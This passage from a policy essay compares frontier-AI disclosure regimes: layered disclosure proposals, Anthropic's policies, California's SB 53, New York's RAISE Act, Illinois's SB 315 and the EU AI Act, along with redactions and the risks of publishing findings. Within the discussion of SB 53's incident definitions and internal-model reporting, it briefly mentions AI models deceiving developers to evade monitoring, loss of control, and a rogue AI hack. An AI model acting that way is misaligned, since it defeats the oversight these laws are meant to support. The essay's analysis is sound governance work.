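Disputes like this give companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with SB 53, and in February 2026 dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics can hold a company to precise promises more easily than to vague ones, so voluntary publication can penalise the more open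 company. Gallagher proposes minimum standards for every developer's framework and independent bodies to check that companies follow them.

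## The case for giving different audiences different information

A report on a dangerous model contains facts that are useful to different people. A bank deciding whether to buy the model needs to know how often the model's safeguards fail. A government tester who wants to repeat an attack needs the exact prompts. Supporters of layered disclosure think a developer should choose an audience for each fact rather than one audience for the whole report.

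The case for giving different audiences different information depends on the claim that the facts most useful to the public are usually different from the facts most useful to an attacker or a competitor. Where that is true, a company can publish the first and restrict the second, and neither choice does much harm.

Giving officials a fuller report than the public one also makes it riskier for a company to lie in public, because officials can compare the two. Legislators and journalists can learn from the public version that a fuller report exists, so they know what to ask officials about.

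Some findings can help attackers even when a developer withholds the details. If it reported that its model could break into company networks, that result would be useful to attackers as well as defenders, even without the prompts and tools. Layered disclosure therefore works better for safeguards, which a company can describe in general terms without exposing a weakness, than for news that a dangerous ability exists.

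### Who would receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and nine colleagues from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, proposes that developers give different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn how a company builds and uses its models, including their architecture, training data and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, such as test results, accidents, near-misses and dangerous abilities. They would also receive descriptions of safeguards, security standards and the screening of staff and customers.

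Officials would use the reports to choose rules and further tests. If a company reported that its model had a new biological ability, for example, national security experts could propose extra evaluations. Developers would use the reports to revise their safety plans, emergency procedures and customer checks. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own. The independent experts, from universities and civil society, would advise both groups and help governments decide what to ask for.

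A company could leave its name off the reports that rivals and experts see but include it in the version governments get. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might guess the name from the tests described.

The scheme protects trade secrets more strictly than it protects dangerous knowledge. Under its biology appendix, only governments would learn which biology papers a company used in training, but governments, rival companies and outside experts would all learn whether the model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. Sharing this more widely is reasonable if the recipients can keep it secret. Kolt and colleagues require strong information security from the experts, but developers mainly have to contribute to join. The scheme also has no precise rule for sorting information that fits two categories, such as a new way of making a model follow instructions, which is both a safeguard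 and a commercial advantage.

The general public would receive nothing beyond what companies already publish, so the scheme does little for buyers or voters.

### Models in use inside the company

Internal use is a good test of layered disclosure because it produces no signals that people outside the company can observe, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out. Charnock and colleagues sort the questions a developer should answer into four categories and consider the risks of answering them.

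The capabilities category covers the internal model's scores on tests of AI research, its relation to released models and its share of the company's computing power. This information would help outsiders judge how dangerous the model might be and how fast the company is progressing. It could also reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest first telling regulators and auditors which family the model belongs to, then publishing this after a short delay. For computing power, they suggest publishing a rough summary, or reporting confidentially if even a summary might intensify the race between companies.

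Information about how a model is used shows how much damage a failure could do. A fault in a model that writes training data could spread to later models, and a model that runs for days without supervision has more time to go wrong. But the details could show competitors a new way of working, so the developer could name the kinds of task publicly and describe the exact workflow only in a confidential report.

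Disclosing safety mitigations reassures outsiders and lets experts look for weaknesses. Some details could also help an attacker, so a company can publish its general training methods and a broad description of its monitoring, and share the rest through secure channels like those auditors use in other industries.

Governance covers who may use the models, what uses the company forbids and how staff report problems. Disclosing this information would help outsiders see whether a few people control a powerful system. But Charnock and colleagues worry that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. They also expect some companies to excuse weak rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. They suggest a public summary, with confidential outside reviews where a company fears embarrassment.

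The table sorts examples from the paper.

| Category | Could be public | Could go to a regulator or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests; broad differences from released models; model family, after a short delay | Model family, before publication; detailed use of computing power |
| Usage | Kinds of task, such as coding or generating training data | Exact workflows; how independently the models work |
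| Safety mitigations | General training methods; a broad account of monitoring | Details of classifiers, monitoring systems and attempts to defeat them |
| Governance | A summary of the rules and of how staff raise concerns | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Dividing information this way can shield companies from scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues, for example, would share details of the models' independence privately, partly because news of weak human oversight could attract attention from the public or regulators. From the public's point of view, that is a reason to publish. A layered scheme can justify secrecy to prevent harm, and perhaps to protect trade secrets, but not to spare a company embarrassment.

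Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give a clearer reason for separating confidential from public information. They would put a company's defences against its own staff in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could exploit a list of access rules and monitoring methods. They think evidence about whether models misbehave on their own is better suited to a public summary. The company could still redact that summary to protect public safety or intellectual property, and should bear in mind that misbehaving AI systems might read it too.

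### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes a law that would cover only the largest developers, for example those with annual revenue of around $100 million or annual spending on research or capital of around $1 billion. Each developer would publish a frontier AI framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework, certify that it was following it, and publish a system card when it released a model.

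PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes a proposal that would let companies redact trade secrets, confidential business information and details that might endanger the public or the model's security. Companies would have to briefly identify each redaction and justify it. The law would forbid a company to lie about following its own framework, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties for violations not corrected within 30 days.

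Anthropic would gain a good deal from the transparency law it proposed. The company had already published a framework and system cards, so the law would require little new from it. The law would also stop competitors from saving effort or avoiding criticism by publishing less, since the disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future". Companies would remain free to write their own safety plans, and Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) called transparency a "light-touch" approach, at a time when the Trump administration had no interest in strict rules.

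The public would also gain if the law required reporting, because a company under competitive pressure could not stop. However, a law that requires a company to publish a plan doesn't prevent it from weakening the plan. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause development, as it did in February 2026, as long as it published the new version.

A larger gap is that the proposal in Anthropic's announcement would not require companies to show redacted passages to anyone outside. Readers would know that something was missing and see the company's reason, but no independent person could check that reason. In that respect the proposal is closer to publication with exceptions than to layered disclosure.

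Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for public Risk Reports that redact details such as training methods and the organisations the company works with. It says the company aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

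### Who decides what stays private

Charnock and colleagues leave decisions about disclosure to companies until the risks are clearer. A company knows the most about what an attacker could use, but it also has the most to gain from calling an embarrassing fact a security risk.

Drug regulation shows that a regulator may reject most of the redactions companies propose when it makes the final decision. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, publishes clinical reports that drug companies submit to it. A company may ask to redact commercially confidential information, but the agency decides. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) counts 454 proposed redactions in the policy's first year, of which the agency rejected 76%, usually because the justification was weak. About half of the rejected proposals covered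 information that was already public. The agency accepted redactions on 134 of roughly 1.3 million pages.

The companies had therefore asked for about four times as many redactions as the agency thought justified. An AI regulator would probably accept a larger share, because some of what a developer wants to hide could help someone attack a power grid. It might also have less influence over developers than EMA has over drug companies, which need the agency's support to get their products approved. Checking redactions also takes staff, and EMA didn't have enough to meet its target of publishing within 60 days of a decision. In July 2016 it was only starting on medicines it had assessed the previous September. A delay like that would make many reports on AI models useless to buyers.

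The regulator can judge a redaction only if it sees the redacted information. Delaney and colleagues argue that where a regulator has the legal authority, a company should not withhold important safety information from it on grounds of confidentiality alone. Arguments about secrecy would then mostly concern the public version.

### When a true summary misleads

A public summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a developer tries ten attacks on its own safeguards. Eight fail, and two succeed every time. The developer tells its regulator all of this, but tells the public that its safeguards "blocked most of the attacks we tried". A customer would probably feel reassured, although anyone who learned either of the two successful attacks could reliably get past the safeguards.

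Labels on redactions help with part of this problem. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, a labelled box in the drug reports marks where a company has removed personal data. Delaney and colleagues want AI developers to explain any missing kinds of evidence too, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving developers only narrow rights to redact, and having the outside evaluators explain whether the redactions affect their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes such a statement, though METR did not mark every removal.

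Readers still can't tell from a label whether a company redacted a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. The disclosure model from the previous section, in which q was the chance that a firm had no result to publish, illustrates how much this matters. Let q now be the chance that a result is truly too dangerous to publish, and assume this chance doesn't depend on how good the result is. If q is 0.25, the formula gives a cut-off of 1/3, so companies can hide the worst third of the results they could safely publish. If a regulator checks the reasons and refuses the false ones, only the dangerous results stay hidden.

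### Publishing later

Delaying publication works for information that is sensitive only for a limited time. A company's plans for a model are less useful to competitors once the model is on sale, and the company can describe a weakness more safely after fixing it. Weapon-making instructions stay dangerous, so a delay does not make them safe to publish.

Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, on 24 February 2026, and its public announcement. The developer could have given a regulator a full report in the first week and published a summary in the seventh.

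A company without a deadline can keep finding reasons to wait, so someone else needs to set the date or event that ends the delay. Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open, asking whether reports should be due on fixed dates or at a threshold of danger, which may be harder to define, and whether governments should receive them on a different schedule from other recipients. Even with a firm deadline, a report published after a six-month delay may describe a model that the company has already replaced. It would not help a network operator who needed a warning, but it would still let the public see what officials had known and whether they had acted.

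### Vouching for the public version

Someone who has read a full report can also tell the public whether a public summary of it is fair. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests that a company could publish a summary of an audit with the auditor's statement that it is fair, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the whole report. A regulator with access to the full evidence could make the same kind of statement about a developer's own summary.

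This arrangement gives away no dangerous detail, and it deals with omissions directly if the regulator has to decide whether reading the full report would change a reader's view of the risk. It would for the company that blocked eight attacks out of ten, so that company would have to rewrite its summary. However, officials who have vouched for a summary may be slow to admit later that it was wrong, and they might also prefer to settle a disagreement quietly. Requiring the regulator to publish refusals as well as approvals would help with that, because readers would learn that a summary was unfair even if nobody could safely tell them why.

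## What current laws publish and what they keep confidential

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that determines which of a frontier developer's information is public and which is confidential. The three state laws are similar. They require companies to publish their safety plans and summaries of their tests, and they keep accident reports confidential. The EU law gives its regulator much more information than the state laws do but guarantees the public less.

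### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025).

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it guards unreleased weights, and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or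 evading control. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

The other public document is a transparency report, due by the time a model is released. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The law requires only summaries, so a company can withhold its prompts and tools. The duty applies only when a model is released, so a model kept inside the company needs no transparency report.

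Large developers instead send their risk summaries for internal models confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule that they give the OES in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries. The Act lets the OES and the attorney general share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no such provision for the internal-use summaries.

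Developers must report a critical safety incident to the OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police. These deadlines matter less than the definition, which is narrow. An event counts only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
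- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the first description, a spy who copied a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone would not trigger a report. California officials said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

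Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from protected employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request state documents. The legislature said it exempted them because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Details of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker, but the name of a company that had an accident two years ago usually couldn't. The exemption still covers the whole document and has no end date.

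The public may learn something from the OES's annual report to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's list of agency reports. The information must be anonymised and aggregated, and CalMatters points out that readers won't learn which models were involved. But anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few developers. If the OES reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any useful description could identify the company.

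Employees provide another confidential route. The Act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. All employees can report violations of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that contractors and outside evaluators get no such protection, although developers often use them to test models. It also finds that the OES lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law.

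The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report, makes a materially misleading statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for those that don't.

Outsiders can also have trouble telling which companies are covered, because coverage depends on how much computing power a company used in training, and companies often keep that private. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large frontier developer. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify.

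### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's online code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act does not cover companies that only build on somebody else's model.

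New York's thresholds, public documents and definition of an incident are nearly the same as California's, but the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires slightly more in the framework. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it.

The larger changes concern reporting to officials. Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, compared with 15 days in California. The office must approve any change to the schedule for internal-use summaries and may share those summaries with other government bodies. The reports and summaries are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. Annual reports with anonymised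 information about incidents begin in 2028.

To identify who is covered, New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement naming their main owners. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded company must name only those with at least 50%.

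The office can also write new rules, including extra requirements to report or publish information after an incident. It could use this power to require developers to send it their frameworks. New York could therefore change which information is public and which is confidential without passing another law. California's OES has no comparable power. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

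### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law firm says Illinois generally chose the stricter version where California and New York differ, such as New York's 72-hour deadline and higher fines, and California's whistleblower protections. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

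The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text, two of its main duties start a year later, when large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. It is entitled to the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, although the company may make the auditor read them on the premises and forbid note-taking.

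The auditor then writes a report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy. If the attorney general asks for the report, the developer may remove the passages that the law allows it to redact. The auditor, a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, can therefore see evidence that the attorney general has no explicit right to see. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests. The drafters apparently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit, but gave them no routine way to do so.

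Illinois will not publish incident reports or internal-use summaries. The state agency's first annual report, which will include anonymised information about incidents, is due by 1 January 2029.

### How federal law could change the state rules

Congress could override these laws. A House draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and a Senate draft (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) would both have displaced state AI laws. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress looked unlikely to act on either draft before the November midterm elections. SB 53 was still in force in mid-November, when Moses (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026) described it as the state's one working law on frontier safety. Moses added that a Justice Department task force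 was targeting California's AI laws.

California may also change its rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to recommend whether to expand incident reporting and require independent verification. Their deadline is 16 November, according to Moses.

Even without a new federal statute, SB 53 defers to federal arrangements in two cases. It doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement forbade a company to reveal a result that SB 53 required it to publish, the company could argue that the agreement prevails. The Act also lets the OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if the developer then reports incidents only to the federal government. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report.

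### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers more companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet this test, and the Commission publishes a list of such models.

The EU AI Act requires few public documents about safety. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, which mainly helps copyright holders. Developers must give the AI Office technical documentation, including test results, when it asks, and give companies that build on the model separate documents explaining its abilities and limits. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the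 AI Office without undue delay.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company looked for, how it tested for them, and what safeguards it added. It must also explain why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

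- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm, such as damage to people's health or property

The European rules would therefore cover the spy who copied a model and hurt nobody.

The public receives less information than regulators do. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice publishes a summary of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's duty to publish does not depend on whether publication is necessary to address those risks. Anyone can read what companies publish under California's law, so Europeans may learn more from those disclosures than from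 the ones made under EU rules.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can still share information with each other and issue warnings. Journalists can also request documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. The three American states make no such public-interest exception for the reports they exempt from disclosure.

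The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

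### Who can check a redaction

All three American states permit the same redactions. A developer may remove information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the unredacted version for at least five years.

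No official has to approve developers' redactions. Hattingh (2025) warned about this in the Lawfare article *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, while the laws were still drafts. At the time, the New York and Illinois bills would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted safety plan. Both final texts omit that right, which brings them closer to California's law, which never included such a check.

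Hattingh points out that almost any information can count as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and its secrecy has commercial value. That could include training data, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, or even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular ability.

Even an honest trade secret redaction can remove what readers most need. If a developer invents an efficient safety test that a competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea, the developer could lawfully remove the whole description, and nobody outside could judge whether the test was any good. A company can also stretch the definition of a trade secret to hide something embarrassing. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after somebody challenges the claim, so a claim stands if nobody can challenge it.

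Protecting trade secrets now could also make it expensive for a government to publish them later. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish pesticide data. Monsanto won protection for data it had submitted while the government was promising secrecy, but not for data it submitted after the promise had ended. Hattingh fears that today's laws will, like that promise, lead companies to expect that their trade secrets are always safe, and that a later legislature may then have to compensate them for publishing those secrets.

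Hattingh proposes barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though they could still redact it for security reasons. Companies would also have to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the company a hearing. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges.

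Defenders of the state laws can cite the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer that gave a false reason for a redaction might also break the ban on misleading statements. The attorney general could probably obtain the redacted text in an investigation, which is presumably why companies have to keep it. But an attorney general needs some reason to investigate, and that reason may be in the redacted text.

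Redactions may not matter much in the documents that companies write themselves. A developer that wants to keep a test secret can write a vaguer summary without having to label or justify the omission. Hattingh's first proposal would therefore help only if regulators also required more detail. Redactions matter more in the Illinois audits, because an outsider writes the report and the company then decides what to remove. The auditor can check the redactions in the company's own documents, but nobody is assigned to check those in the auditor's report. Illinois could fix this before the first audits in 2028 by giving the attorney general the unredacted reports.

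### What federal records law protects

State exemptions don't bind federal agencies. If a developer gives information to CAISI or another federal body, anyone can request it under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person.

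The Supreme Court made this exemption much broader in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Lower courts had long held that such information was confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm, or to make it harder for the government to get similar information. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least where two things are true:

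1. The owner customarily and actually keeps it private.
2. The government received it under an assurance of privacy.

The Court left open whether the second condition is necessary.

A developer that gives CAISI an unpublished test report under a confidentiality agreement would probably meet both conditions. It would not have to show that competitors could use the report, so an embarrassing result that is of no use to them can qualify if it counts as commercial information.

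Since 2016, an agency withholding information under Exemption 4 has had to show that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, and judges disagree about how much this requirement adds. The exemption also covers only information that the government obtained from someone else, so the results of CAISI's own tests on a model may fall outside it, except where they reveal something the company supplied. For results outside the exemption, the agency would need another ground for secrecy, such as classification. A developer can therefore be more confident that its own report will stay secret than that government testers' findings will.

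### Carnegie's study of SB 53

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how California should put SB 53 into practice. The study describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check their claims.

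The study calls the law "a critical first step" and finds that its effects will depend on choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for independent testing, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

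The second of those recommendations makes sense because the definition of an incident is narrow and lets important events go unreported. The description of the law as "trust but verify" is harder to accept, because SB 53 gives the OES summaries written by the companies but no audit and no right to see redacted passages. The law currently relies far more on trust than on verification, which the study partly concedes by calling for stronger independent testing.

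Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works at the OES, which receives the confidential reports. According to the study, all three finished their work on it before they moved. The moves show how small the pool of experts is, which is a practical problem for a law that needs officials to check companies' work. The moves don't show that anyone shaped the findings to suit a future employer, and some of the recommendations would increase scrutiny of developers.

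### The four regimes compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | AI Office can enforce since August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary |
| Public | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report; list of large developers | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report; list of large developers | Summary of training content; list of models with systemic risk; summaries of framework and Model Report where necessary |
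| Confidential | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; employees' reports | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; employees' reports; auditor's working papers | Full framework and Model Report; technical documentation; incident reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
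| Who is entitled to see redacted passages | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company, unless the office writes a new rule | The auditor, for the company's own documents | The AI Office |
| First official report on incidents | January 2027, anonymised | January 2028, anonymised | January 2029, anonymised | No equivalent annual report in the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

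## Does publishing help attackers? AI tests and nuclear security

California, New York and Illinois all let a developer redact information to protect public safety or national security. Those redactions make people safer only if publishing the information would help attackers more than defenders. Most people in the debate accept that publishing a finding helps both groups but disagree about which gains more, and the answer can vary by finding.

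### What the balance depends on

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what a researcher would need to know to judge whether publishing helps attackers. The paper followed an argument over GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that attackers could do so too. One of them objected that in computer security, people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers were relying on lessons from computer security without checking whether those lessons applied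 to AI.

How much publishing helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or trading with each other, and whether they have the skill and money to use it. Attackers gain most when they can apply a finding they couldn't have made themselves. A discovery that only a few of the world's best scientists could make therefore helps many attackers, and a ready-made attack helps even beginners.

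How much publishing helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the problem, how many more people would work on a fix if they heard about it, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That works for researchers who might all follow the same policy, but it is less useful when the other discoverer is a foreign laboratory that will decide for itself.

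It is usually better to publish software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices, hotels and apartment buildings that let anyone with an ordinary key to one door work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Nuclear engineering in the 1960s is a more extreme case, because publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone protect against them.

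A rough sum shows how much depends on the speed of the fix. Suppose attackers need *a* days to turn a published finding into an attack, and defenders need *d* days to fix the problem once they hear about it. If *d* is larger than *a*, publishing leaves people exposed for

d − a days.

If nobody publishes, attackers may still find the problem themselves, with probability *p*. Defenders then take *s* days to notice the attacks and another *d* days to fix the problem, so the expected exposure is

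p × (s + d) days.

For a software flaw with a = 7, d = 14, p = ½ and s = 30, publishing exposes people for 7 days and silence exposes them for an expected 22 days, so publishing is safer. If the fix takes ten years (d = 3,650), as it might for locks, and the other values stay the same, publishing exposes people for 3,643 days and silence for an expected 1,840, so silence is safer.

The numbers are invented, and the sum gives every day of exposure equal weight. It also leaves out private warnings, which can be better than both alternatives when a few people can make the fix for everybody, as software companies can but locksmiths can't.

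### Why a model's abilities are harder to fix

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make people less safe in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that attacks using AI often exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked the voice of a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which can't be patched like a software flaw. Software that detects fakes helps only a little, because attackers can train their fakes to get past it and somebody would have to monitor the calls.

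This argument applies less well to the models that worry governments in 2026, because a model that breaks into computers exploits flaws that people can patch, although it can then find others. Its developer can add safeguards or delay its release, but these steps protect people only until another company builds a similar model. In the sum, *d* therefore has no clear end. Network operators can install updates faster, restrict access and monitor their systems more closely, and a published warning may persuade them to do so. These measures reduce the harm from many attacks but don't remove the model's ability to carry them out.

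Shevlane and Dafoe also leave the other benefits of openness out of their framework, such as holding laboratories accountable for the safety of their work. A finding that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worth publishing if it shows voters that officials are ignoring a danger.

### Results, methods and working attacks

A headline result, a test method and a working attack carry very different risks.

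Publishing a headline result, such as a score, mainly helps criminals who already have access to the model. In science and mathematics, it can reveal more, since a capable team that knows a problem has a solution will work on it harder and give up less easily.

Other experts need the test method to repeat a result, but a skilled attacker could also learn from it how to get more out of a model. The decision to publish should therefore depend on how much of the method is standard practice and how much is new.

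A working attack is a program that breaks into a particular system, or a prompt that gets past a particular model's safeguards. Beginners can use it immediately, but the only defenders who need the attack itself are those who can fix the flaw or test the fix. Those defenders should get it first, in private, and everyone else can usually wait until the flaw is fixed.

Withholding the method or the attack delays attackers, but perhaps not for long. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that even a paper without code often leads others to do work that makes the idea easier to use.

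### The published test of Claude Mythos Preview

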